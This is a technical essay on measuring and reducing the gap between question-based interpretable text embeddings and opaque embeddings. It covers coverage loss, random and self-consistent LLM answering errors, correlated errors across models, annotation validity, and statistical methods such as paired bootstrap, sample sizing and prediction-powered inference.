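An extra question can lower the score because the readout has to estimate more weights. Each answer enters the regression as eight time-lagged copies in this comparison, so 674 questions produce 5,392 inputs before any pruning. If the answers to the new questions are mostly noise, estimating their weights can hurt the score more than the answers help it. This may be why the score fell most with Mistral, whose answers were the weakest.

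The 0.009 gain from better answers also has more than one source. About 0.0065 comes from replacing Mistral with LLaMA-3 and worked examples, again averaged over the two lists. The remaining 0.0025 comes from averaging the models' answers, and part of that could come from graded answers rather than from less random error.

The ensemble consists of two small models from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor substitute for an oracle. Its advantage over Mistral is the gain from one particular improvement, and the full answering loss could be much larger. The coverage loss is unknown for the same reason. The experiment is worth repeating with current models because both the size of the gains and their order could change.

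### Better questions with the same answering method

Sun and colleagues compared their contrastive questions with questions from a prompt adapted from QA-Emb, using classifier heads to answer both lists. The contrastive questions raised the mean similarity correlation from 65.20 to 77.60. The AnglE embedding scored 85.93, so better questions closed 60% of the gap to AnglE. They closed 49% of that gap for clustering and 31% for retrieval.

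The QA-Emb list has 10,654 questions and the contrastive list has 9,614. The contrastive list did better despite being shorter, so its length can't explain the improvement. Both sets of heads use embeddings from UAE-Large-V1. The AnglE reference scores come from the same model, so the reference had no information that was unavailable to the heads.

Sun and colleagues used different similarity limits to remove duplicates from the two lists. They dropped a contrastive question if its cosine similarity to one they had already kept was above 0.8, but the limit for the other, longer list was 0.925. The longer list could therefore keep more near-duplicates, so its 10,654 questions are less varied than one would expect from the count.

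The two lists also differed in answer quality. The heads' answers matched GPT-4o-mini's 96% of the time on the contrastive questions and 93% on the others. On held-out texts, the heads for the contrastive questions found 97% of GPT-4o-mini's "yes" answers, but GPT-4o-mini had answered "no" in 26% of the cases where they answered "yes". The figures for the other list were 94% and 28%. When all questions are pooled, these rates imply correlations with GPT-4o-mini's answers of roughly 0.83 and 0.78. A difference of this size is unlikely to explain most of a 12-point improvement.

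This comparison gives only one column of the two-way table. Having GPT-4o-mini answer both lists would fill in another column and show how much of the remaining 8.3 points comes from the heads' mistakes. For the full search dataset, the estimated cost of answering 10,000 questions was just under three cents per passage. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 sentence pairs would cost about $110 per list, and probably less because sentences are shorter than passages.

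### When more questions stop helping

Sun and colleagues also shortened their contrastive list and found that the similarity score levelled off at around 3,000 questions. Oda and colleagues provide a second scaling curve from their question hierarchy. They split a corpus into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five at every further level and wrote questions for the clusters at each level. Deeper levels therefore have more questions, and more specific ones. The table covers the second to fourth levels, with a probability threshold of 0.5 for "yes".

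| Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (no questions) | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

The last step quadrupled the number of questions and raised similarity by only 0.5 points but retrieval by 4.3, so the deepest level contained useful information that the level above lacked. A builder who tested only similarity would have stopped at 3,462 questions and missed the retrieval gain. Similarity stayed 6.7 points below AnglE, so a flat similarity curve does not mean that the questions cover everything in the embedding.

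For tasks that compare vectors by cosine similarity, without a fitted readout, the curve has to flatten eventually. A list of questions from one generator is like a sample from all the questions that generator would write, so as the list grows, the cosine between two texts approaches the value that the full set would give.

We can estimate how fast this happens from the number of "yes" answers that two texts share. In the similarity tests by Sun and colleagues, two texts shared an average of 449 "yes" answers out of 9,614 questions. If the questions were independent draws, the random error in that count would be about 15% with 1,000 questions, 8% with 3,000 and 5% with the whole list. Beyond a few thousand, adding questions removes little random error. It also doesn't add topics that the generator never covers. If the generator never produces questions about sarcasm, another 10,000 questions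 from it won't help with sarcasm.

Bad answers can also make the score level off as questions are added. In QA-Emb, Mistral's score peaked at 518 questions, while the ensemble's was still rising slightly at 674. Someone with only Mistral's answers might have concluded that the question list was complete.

Deeper levels of the hierarchy have both more questions and more specific ones, so comparing levels also mixes these two effects. To separate them, Oda and colleagues randomly sampled the deeper questions to match the number at the higher levels, using five random seeds. With a "yes" threshold of 0.3, broad and specific questions gave about the same similarity scores when their numbers matched, so the advantage of the deeper levels at that threshold seems to come from having more questions.

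With a threshold of 0.7, the broader questions did better, particularly when there were few of them. At that threshold, the answer to a specific question was "no" for almost every text, so it contained little information. Which questions are best can therefore depend on the rule that turns probabilities into answers, and a comparison of question lists at one threshold may come out differently at another.

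Scaling curves also have to come from a single implementation. Oda and colleagues reran CQG-MBQA and got a similarity score of 79.28, compared with the original 77.60. Their version had 16,419 questions, but the original curve was already flat by 9,614 questions, so the extra questions probably explain little of the difference. That 1.7-point difference is more than three times the gain from quadrupling the number of questions within the hierarchy.

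### Choosing concepts by the errors they fix

A much shorter list can be enough if the builder chooses its entries to fix specific errors. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, tested this with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as a long list of values that are mostly zero. They treat each feature as a candidate concept and select features by comparing a small concept model with an opaque "teacher" model that uses the same encoder:

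1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts selected so far.
2. Find the inputs with the largest remaining errors, and the parts of those inputs that the teacher uses but the concept model does not.
3. Among the features that are active in those parts, add the one that best explains the remaining error.
4. Retrain the concept model, and repeat until it comes close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

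The third step picks the candidate feature with the largest ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c is the feature's values across all inputs and R is the matrix of remaining errors. Dividing by ‖c‖ prevents a feature from being picked just because its values are large.

On six image datasets, guided selection used between 34 and 447 concepts, and its accuracy ranged from 2.2 points below the teacher's to 1.1 points above it. On average, it used 145 concepts and ended 0.4 points below the teacher, while random selection used 231 and ended 2.1 points below. The two methods differed most on skin lesions, where guided selection ended 2.2 points below the teacher with 447 concepts and random selection ended 11.7 points below with 428. The lists were almost equally long, so the number of concepts can't explain that difference.

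A longer list gave lower accuracy in one text experiment. The task was to classify sentences in medical abstracts by their role, such as stating a method or a result. Stammer and colleagues reached 76.0% accuracy with 100 selected concepts, while a linear readout on 25,893 features reached 73.6%. The larger set should contain at least as much information, so the readout probably had too many weights to estimate.

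These results don't show that 100 written questions would be enough. The encoder computes each feature's value directly, without anyone answering a question, and a feature gets a name only after it is selected. Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe the selected text features and another predict their values from the descriptions. The predictions correlated with the real values at only 0.53 on the medical abstracts and 0.47 on news articles, so much of what a feature measures could be lost when a builder turns its description into a question.

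The method also can't select a concept that the autoencoder has not learned. Stammer and colleagues track how much of the variance in the teacher's outputs the selected concepts explain, and treat a plateau as a sign that the candidate pool has reached its limit. A plateau with written questions can reasonably be read the same way, as a sign that more questions from the same source would add little, though another source might still help.

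Benara and colleagues suggest a similar approach for written questions, in which an LLM summarises the texts with the largest prediction errors and writes new questions about them. But if wrong answers caused those errors, the LLM may write new questions when none are missing. Using oracle answers to find the errors avoids this problem, and averaging answers at least removes errors from random noise.

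### Paraphrases as a control

Without oracle answers, we can't tell from a rising score whether new questions added content or reduced noise. Five overlapping questions could produce much of the gain from averaging five replies to one question, even if the first question already covered everything relevant.

The 29 questions that QA-Emb kept after pruning include two nearly identical ones about locations, three about dialogue, three about sensations, two about planning and two about philosophical thoughts. The location questions have average weights of 0.547 and 0.545, relative to the most important question. Ridge regression tends to split weight equally between two inputs that measure the same thing, so these two probably act as one question answered twice.

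A builder can measure this effect by adding paraphrases of old questions, which bring no new content, and comparing them with the same number of new questions:

1. Start with the small list, and count how many new questions the large list adds.
2. Write the same number of paraphrases, spread evenly over the old questions.
3. Have a careful person answer both versions of each question for a sample of inputs. Replace any paraphrase that gets different answers because its meaning has changed.
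4. Collect the answerer's replies to the paraphrases and the new questions in the same way, with each question in a separate prompt.
5. Fit three readouts, using the small list alone, the small list with the paraphrases, and the small list with the new questions.

Suppose the small list scores 0.76 with actual answers, as in the invented table. Adding paraphrases raises the score to 0.79, while adding new questions instead raises it to 0.82. Half of the apparent benefit of the new questions is therefore available without new content. The remaining 0.03 is a fairly cautious estimate of what the new content adds, because paraphrases usually reduce noise in the old answers more than questions about something else do. The table's oracle column gives the exact figure, 0.04.

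The paraphrases should stay separate entries in the vector. If the builder averages them with the original answers, the readout has fewer weights to estimate than it does with the new questions, which makes the comparison unfair. Keeping them separate also controls for some of the leakage that grows with the number of entries, since the paraphrases give the answerer as many extra chances to record irrelevant information as the new questions do.

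With classifier heads, each paraphrase needs its own head, trained on the language model's replies to that wording, because a copy of the old head would repeat its mistakes. The builder should also use hard answers for this test, because the soft answers of two heads together can reveal more about the encoder's embedding than those of either head alone.

The control works less well when an answerer makes the same mistake under every wording. For example, an answerer might always count vaccination as a "treatment". Its answers to paraphrases of the treatment question will repeat the mistake, while a new question about vaccination lets the readout correct for it. The new question then appears to add content, although correct answers to the old question might have been enough.

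Benara and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Oda and colleagues do not report such a control. The limits on duplicate questions in CQG-MBQA come closest, because the list from the QA-Emb prompt could contain more near-paraphrases and scored lower, even though it was longer. But an LLM also wrote the two lists in different ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much noise the near-paraphrases removed.

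## Questions that are misread the same way every time

In the accuracy tests by Benara and colleagues, the models did worst when asked whether a text is about mathematics research. They answered "yes" to most texts, so their accuracy was near chance. The dataset has 8,898 texts, and its negative examples come from fields such as chemistry and usually contain numbers, mathematical notation and statistics.

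Benara and colleagues blame the difficulty of the task and the lack of a prompt written for it. Their standard prompt contains only the text, the question and a request to answer yes or no and then explain, with no definition of mathematics research. The models seem to have answered a broader question, such as "Does the text use mathematics?" If so, they could make the same errors every time, and averaging a thousand replies would not remove them.

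### Repeatable answers to a different question

Let q be the question on the list and q′ the question that the answerer in effect answers. Averaging the replies leaves only the part that recurs. If that part is the answer to q′, then A∞ is the score of the list with q replaced by q′, and the misreading loss is the resulting drop in score.

Measurement theory separates *reliability* from *validity*. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* explains the difference with a scheme from political science. A researcher starts with a background concept, the loose collection of meanings that a word like "democracy" has, and chooses one specific meaning for the study. A measure is valid if it tracks that meaning, and reliable if other people get the same results with it. Counting a keyword, for example, is perfectly reliable but often measures something other than the intended concept.

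Suppose a builder has 1,000 abstracts, of which 250 report mathematics research, 250 use mathematics in another field and 500 do neither. The true answers to q correlate with the target at 0.60. One answerer understands the question but gets about 18% of its answers wrong at random. The other answers "yes" for every abstract that uses mathematics. Among abstracts with the same true answer, neither answerer's errors are related to the target.

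| | Random errors | Same misreading every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two replies | 70% | 100% |
| Reliability | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with the target, one reply | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the target, average of five | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the target, no random error | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the target, oracle answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Single replies from the two answerers predict the target equally well. Repeating the questions exposes the first answerer's problem and mostly fixes it. But repetition makes the second answerer look ideal, because its replies agree perfectly and show no loss from random error. Only the oracle answers reveal the missing 0.25.

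### Why the loss looks like a missing question

With the second answerer, no entry in the vector answers q, even though q is on the list. The effects are the same as if q were missing. The opaque embedding adds information beyond the answers, the prediction errors cluster in texts from chemistry and physics, and a new question such as "Does the text prove a theorem?" may well raise the score. Without oracle answers, the builder can measure only E − A∞, which combines coverage loss and misreading loss.

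The 0.25 is misreading loss because true answers to q would recover it. But this classification depends on the entry's name. If the builder renames the entry "Does the text use mathematics?" and changes nothing else, every answer becomes correct, O falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and the whole 0.25 becomes coverage loss. The score stays the same, but the label no longer misleads readers, and the builder can see which question is still missing.

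The remedy depends on why the answerer misread the question. If clearer wording or a definition with examples corrects the answers, the answerer could answer q but didn't know what the builder meant. If only a different answerer gets them right, the first one probably lacked the knowledge or ability. If careful people who see only the question also answer q′, the question as written means q′, and the intended question is missing from the list in the ordinary sense.

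### When a correction lowers the score

Sometimes q′ predicts the target better than q does. In the same 1,000 abstracts, suppose that the target correlates at 0.60 with whether a text uses mathematics (q′), and that also knowing whether it reports mathematics research (q) doesn't improve the prediction. True answers to q then correlate with the target at only 0.35, so the misreading loss is −0.25 and correcting the question lowers the score.

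This is leakage that survives thresholding, much like the leakage in the bird models that used a distinctive head to answer questions about the wings. The builder can have both accurate labels and a good score by keeping the old answers under the label "Does the text use mathematics?" and adding the corrected answers as a new entry. In the example, this brings the score back to 0.60 and gives the weight to the property that predicts the target.

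The same problem affects the choice of wording. A builder who tries 20 versions of a question and keeps the one with the best task score may choose a wording that is misread in a way that raises the score.

### Wrong answers that survive resampling

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models repeat the same mistake. For each factual question, they compared the model's most likely answer with 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

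They tested five Qwen2.5 models and four Llama 3 models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this also holds for questions about a text, a better answerer will mainly reduce the loss from random errors, so misreadings will make up a larger share of the remaining answering loss.

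Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. One method, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. When the errors varied between samples, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two datasets. For self-consistent errors, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. This is partly because self-consistent errors, by definition, never vary, while correct answers sometimes do.

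The models were answering open factual questions, not yes/no questions about a text, and only the random sampling changed. Rewording the questions might have removed some of the errors.

A second model can help find such errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve a classifier that detects errors from a model's internal activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding activations from Llama 3.1-70B raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.879.

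### Errors that several models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. For 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture.

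These figures are compatible with the 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly. Open questions also allow many more wrong answers than multiple-choice questions do.

Neither measure works directly for yes/no questions, because two models that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same texts. If each model is wrong about 10% of texts and their errors are independent, both would be wrong about 1% of texts. If both are wrong about 6%, their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

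This overlap limits what a mixed panel of models can correct. Suppose three models each misread about 10% of texts, including 6% that all three misread, and their other errors are independent. Their majority vote is wrong on about 6.5% of texts. Adding more models that misread the same 6% can't reduce the error rate below 6%. The Dawid-Skene method has the same limit.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

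Voting beat the models' average accuracy of 74.5% by almost ten points, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help because the models fail together. Voting lost to the best model partly because the weakest models, with accuracies below 60%, had equal votes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for their view that the group collectively "knows" the answers.

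An error shared by nearly every model can point to a fault in the question. Of the ten hardest questions, two depended on a document that the models did not receive, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and one had an answer option that stated a percentage as "thirty" in words but 10 in figures.

Anyone choosing models for a panel should compare their errors on a labelled sample, since models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a way to screen models without task labels. The method compresses two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts, both separately and together. The more space joint compression saves, the more patterns the responses share. The method also adjusts for how often each character code occurs.

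Tieman and Markou applied this method to 38 models and measured shared errors on ten benchmarks, with five samples per question. Their measure corrects for wrong options that most models choose, and a score of 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar responses and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The partial rank correlation between difference in responses and shared errors was only −0.22, so the method is useful for narrowing down candidates but can't replace labels.

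Some apparent overlap in errors comes from the test itself. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Before concluding that an answerer misunderstands several questions, the builder should use a new seed for each reply and vary the option order and the worked examples. QA-Emb's few-shot prompt, by contrast, puts the same five examples before every question.

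### Finding a misread question

*Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between models can be useful evidence but doesn't show that they are independent. To find a misreading that they share, a builder needs some true answers and can get the most from them as follows:

1. Write down what the question is supposed to mean, and at least one other way to read it.
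2. Collect texts for which the two readings have different answers, and label them by the intended reading.
3. Take a random sample of texts on which all the replies agree, with some unanimous "yes" cases and some unanimous "no" cases, and have a careful person label them.
4. Ask the question again with a definition, and then with a neutral code in place of the property's name.
5. Use all the labelled texts to look for features that predict the wrong answers.

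The second step matters because an ordinary sample may contain very few texts that separate q from q′. If only 2% of texts use mathematics in another field, an answerer that wrongly answers "yes" for all of them can still be 98% accurate. Most of the dataset in Benara and colleagues' test consisted of such cases, so the same misreading reduced accuracy to near chance. The builder should also include cases where the misreading would give a false "no", such as a mathematics paper described without symbols or numbers.

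Oda and colleagues already filter questions using hard negatives from neighbouring clusters, as CQG-MBQA does. But a question can pass this filter even when the model misreads it, as long as the misreading also separates the clusters.

Builders often skip the third step because disagreements seem like the obvious place to look for errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends that people review the texts on which models disagree. This finds unclear rules efficiently, but it can't find a misreading that every model shares.

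*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) has the same limitation. It reviewed 46 texts about the minimum wage on which the best models disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in many cases, and both the annotators and the models were wrong in a few. Correcting for the annotators' errors would have given GPT-4o an accuracy of 91%, but according to the study this figure shouldn't be relied on, because nobody had checked the texts on which the models and annotators agreed.

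For the fourth step, *Codebook LLMs* (2024) provides two tests. One replaces the category names in a political science codebook with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", and the other matches each real name with the definition of a different category. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did worse on both, so they were relying on what the names usually mean. Newer models may follow definitions better, but builders can easily run both tests on their own answerer.

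For a yes/no question, the builder can replace the property's name with a placeholder by asking "Does the text have property P?" and defining P. If the answers change greatly, the everyday meaning of the name was probably influencing the original ones. Unchanged answers don't rule out a misreading, because it may be present in both versions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) also varies the worked examples independently of the definitions, because a model can use either to choose a label.

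The last step often reveals what q′ is. In the invented example, the second answerer is wrong about 250 of the 750 texts whose true answer is "no", and those 250 are exactly the ones that use mathematics, so one feature predicts every error. Purely random errors would have no such predictor. The other answers in the vector are convenient features to search because each is already described in words. With hundreds of features, some will predict errors by chance, so the builder should check any apparent predictor on newly labelled texts.

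The model's explanations can also suggest a candidate for q′, although a model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer.

### Repairing the question

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends changing only the codebook entries that the diagnosis showed to be faulty, one at a time, so that the effect of each change is visible. The new wording should state when a label applies, what it includes and what it excludes. For the mathematics question, it could say that the text must report a new mathematical result or method, and that using statistics to analyse an experiment is not enough. An example of a text that qualifies and one of a text that does not would help.

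*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested such a revision on texts about an adversary's domestic politics. Three people and 13 models classified the texts again after the researchers added clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the people, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64.

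Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the three people were the researchers themselves, classifying the same texts for a second time. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the answers are more valid. Longer instructions can make small answerers worse, as they did for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in this study. QA-Emb used an earlier version of Mistral-7B, so adding detailed definitions to its questions could have made some of the answers worse.

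### When people misunderstand the question too

Human annotators can share a misreading, especially if they discussed difficult cases together or learned from the same misleading example. If they all answer q′ in the first example, the whole 0.25 appears as coverage loss. The builder would then look for new questions, even though the annotators had misunderstood an existing one.

More annotators with the same training would not reveal a shared misreading. It is better to have the question's author label some hard cases, or to use texts whose answers are known from another source, such as the subject of the journal. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) suggests asking annotators to mark the expression they based each label on. In its study of evaluative language, the guidelines did not say whether to label explicit evaluations, implicit ones or both, and neither people nor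 models agreed well enough to be reliable. The marked expressions would show which rule each annotator was following.

High agreement between models may be a particularly poor guide to whether they measure the right thing when a concept is contested. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that language models tend to agree more than people do on tasks such as identifying hate speech. This can hide legitimate differences of opinion.

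The pattern of agreement helps to separate a misreading from an ambiguous question:

| Models agree with one another | Informed readers agree with one another | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, with the models | Correct answers or a misunderstanding shared by all |
| Yes | Yes, against the models | The models misread the question |
| No | Yes | Random errors or weak models |
| No | No | The question or text is ambiguous |

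*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* gives good evidence for the last row. It used 100 texts from each of its 14 tasks and measured disagreement between the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. On the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

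Some of these texts have no single true answer. A paper on mathematical physics, for example, could reasonably count as mathematics research or not. A rule that counts every unclear case as "no" would raise agreement without making the answers more valid. The study proposes keeping such cases separate and calculating a range for the share of "yes" answers. If 200 of 1,000 texts are clearly "yes", 700 are clearly "no" and 100 are ambiguous, that share lies between 20% and 30%.

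A builder can do something similar with O by fitting the readout twice, once with every ambiguous case set to "yes" and once with them all set to "no". A large difference between the two scores means the misreading loss depends on how the builder resolves the ambiguity. The scores don't strictly bound O, because a mixture of answers could score above or below both. The builder can also split the question. "Is the main result mathematical?" and "Does the text use advanced mathematics?" leave fewer borderline cases than a single question about mathematics research, and the readout can give each its own weight.

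## Error bars, sample sizes and the choice of remedy

A builder usually has true answers for only a few hundred inputs, so every estimated loss has a margin of error. In the invented example, the coverage loss was 0.06 and the misreading and random-error losses were 0.04 each. If each figure could be off by 0.05, the builder couldn't tell which loss was largest.

Oracle answers also take a long time to collect. With 400 inputs and 500 questions, experts would need about 560 hours to give 200,000 answers at ten seconds each. Pruning the list to 30 questions first reduces this to 33 hours, but pruning based on the answerer's replies may discard useful questions that the answerer handles badly.

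### Comparing scores on the same inputs

The losses are differences between scores, so much of the chance variation cancels if all four scores come from the same test inputs. Suppose a readout is 84% accurate with oracle answers and 76% accurate with the answerer's replies, on the same 400 inputs. Predictions from both sources are right on 72% of inputs, only those from oracle answers on 12%, and only those from the answerer's replies on 4%. The standard error of the 8-point difference is 2.0 points, versus 2.8 points if each accuracy came from a separate set of 400 inputs. A 95% interval of ±2 points would require about 1,500 shared inputs.

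Readers can't work out the paired standard error from the standard errors of the two scores alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends also reporting the differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores.

A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for any kind of score, including a correlation:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
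2. Calculate E, O, A∞ and A₁ on this draw, and subtract to get the losses.
3. Repeat this many times. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, uses 10,000 draws.
4. For each loss, take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Resampling has to keep all of an input's repeated replies together, because five replies about one text are not five independent observations. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups for this reason. Inputs can form groups too. Neighbouring snippets in the fMRI data share most of their ten words, so the story is the proper unit to resample. QA-Emb's test set has only two stories, too few for a useful interval.

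The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when two readouts rarely disagree. If they disagree on five inputs and the oracle readout is right every time, the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.013, because almost every resample includes at least one of the five. An exact McNemar test, which treats each disagreement as a coin flip, gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. In *Lost in the Request*, 20 of 114 comparisons had fewer than ten disagreements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small paired comparisons and found that all non-Bayesian intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should. It recommends a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

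Averaging repeated replies also narrows the interval. For a coding benchmark with 164 tasks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points if the researcher also averages replies.

### Fitting the readout on enough inputs

A readout scores too high on the inputs used to fit it, and this inflation is usually larger for an embedding with thousands of entries than for 30 answers. Testing on the training inputs would therefore exaggerate the coverage loss. With few labelled inputs, a builder can use cross-validation, which fits the readout on most of the inputs, tests it on the rest, and repeats with different splits until every input has been tested.

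Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show in *Cross-validation* that the usual confidence intervals from this procedure can be far too narrow, because every input is used for both fitting and testing. Their *nested* version repeats cross-validation within subsets of the data to estimate the variance better. This takes many model fits, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) develops a faster method for penalized-regression readouts. A builder who combines cross-validation with the bootstrap should keep all copies of an input on the same side of each split, so that the readout isn't tested on inputs it was fitted on.

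A subtler problem is that readouts fitted on few inputs predict worse. If a linear regression estimates p weights from n inputs, its expected squared error on new inputs is approximately

unexplained variance × (1 + p / (n − p − 1))

With 100 questions, the error is 50% larger with 300 training inputs than it would be with unlimited data, but only 1% larger with 10,000. The table shows the effect on the invented example, where O is 0.84 and A₁ is 0.76 with unlimited data, assuming these scores are shares of variance explained (R²).

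| Training inputs | O | A₁ | Answering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for both | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 300 for both | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 300 for O, 10,000 for A₁ | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the easiest mistake to make, because true answers are scarce and the answerer's replies are plentiful. The answering loss almost disappears and the coverage loss grows by the same amount, so the builder would look for new questions even though bad answers cause most of the gap.

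Fitting every readout on the same 300 inputs avoids this mistake, but the resulting losses apply only to that training size. Here the answering loss is 0.12 rather than 0.08, because weights for noisy answers are harder to estimate. The builder can fit all the readouts on 100, 200 and 300 inputs to see whether the losses are still changing. Ridge regression and a shorter list of questions both reduce the problem. If 30 questions could also reach 0.84 with unlimited data, 300 inputs would be enough for an O of 0.82.

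### How many labels an error rate needs

If an answerer has an error rate e and an expert checks n random answers, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(e(1 − e) / n)

For an error rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.030 with 100 labels and 0.015 with 400. The 95% interval is about 4% to 16% with 100 labels and 7% to 13% with 400. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many labels.

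These figures are less helpful when "yes" is rare. If 5% of the true answers are "yes", 400 random labels include only about 20 of them, and a sensitivity of 0.85 estimated from those 20 has a standard error of 0.08. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that 100 true "yes" cases would narrow the interval to about ±8.5 points, and notes that finding that many may be the main difficulty. At a 5% rate, an expert would have to label about 2,000 random texts to find them.

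Sampling by predicted answer finds these cases faster. In the earlier example with a 5% yes-rate and a 4% error rate, the answerer records "yes" for 86 of every 1,000 texts, and 48 of those answers are right. If an expert labels 200 recorded "yes" answers and 200 recorded "no" answers, the sample contains about 112 true "yes" cases, compared with 20 in a random sample of 400. After weighting each group by its real size, the standard error of the overall error rate falls from 0.010 to 0.004. Random sampling would need about five times as many labels to match that.

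This doesn't solve the problem for sensitivity, which depends on the few true "yes" cases among the recorded "no" answers. The estimated sensitivity is 1.00 if the expert finds none among the 200, 0.91 if the expert finds one, and 0.84 if the expert finds two. Dividing the "no" answers into groups by their probability helps, because most missed cases should be close to the threshold. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this for measuring how much harmful content a filter misses. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person still decides every sampled case. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that dividing the sample into groups generally gives more precise accuracy estimates for the same number of labels.

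No single sample can be ideal for hundreds of questions. A random sample is the safest choice for O, with extra labels for the rare questions that matter most.

Replacing the expert with a stronger model is risky here. In simulations with 10% positive cases, *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) used LLM labels to evaluate a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95%. When the labels' specificity was below 95%, every estimate of the classifier's sensitivity was too low.

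### Combining a few true labels with many model answers

In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a small labelled sample corrects an estimate based on many model answers. For an average, such as the share of texts whose true answer is "yes", the formula is

estimate = mean model answer on unlabelled inputs + mean of (true answer − model answer) on labelled inputs

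In the rare-"yes" example, the model's yes-rate is 8.6%. If the true rate on 400 labelled texts is 3.6 points lower than the model's rate on the same texts, the corrected estimate is 5.0%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies the model's answers by a number λ in both parts. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen λ makes it more precise. The table shows the standard error of the yes-rate with 400 labelled and 9,600 unlabelled texts.

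| Method | Balanced question, 11.5% errors | Rare "yes", 4% errors |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| PPI with the best λ | 0.016 | 0.008 |

For the balanced question, even the basic version helps about as much as doubling the number of labels. For the rare question, it hardly helps without tuning, because the model makes almost as many errors as there are true "yes" cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning sample sizes.

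An older correction for yes-rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses error rates instead:

true yes-rate = (recorded yes-rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.086 − 0.04) / (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.05. If the builder had measured the false-positive rate as 5% instead of 4%, the result would be 0.04. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) therefore uses most of its checks on true "no" cases when the content is rare.

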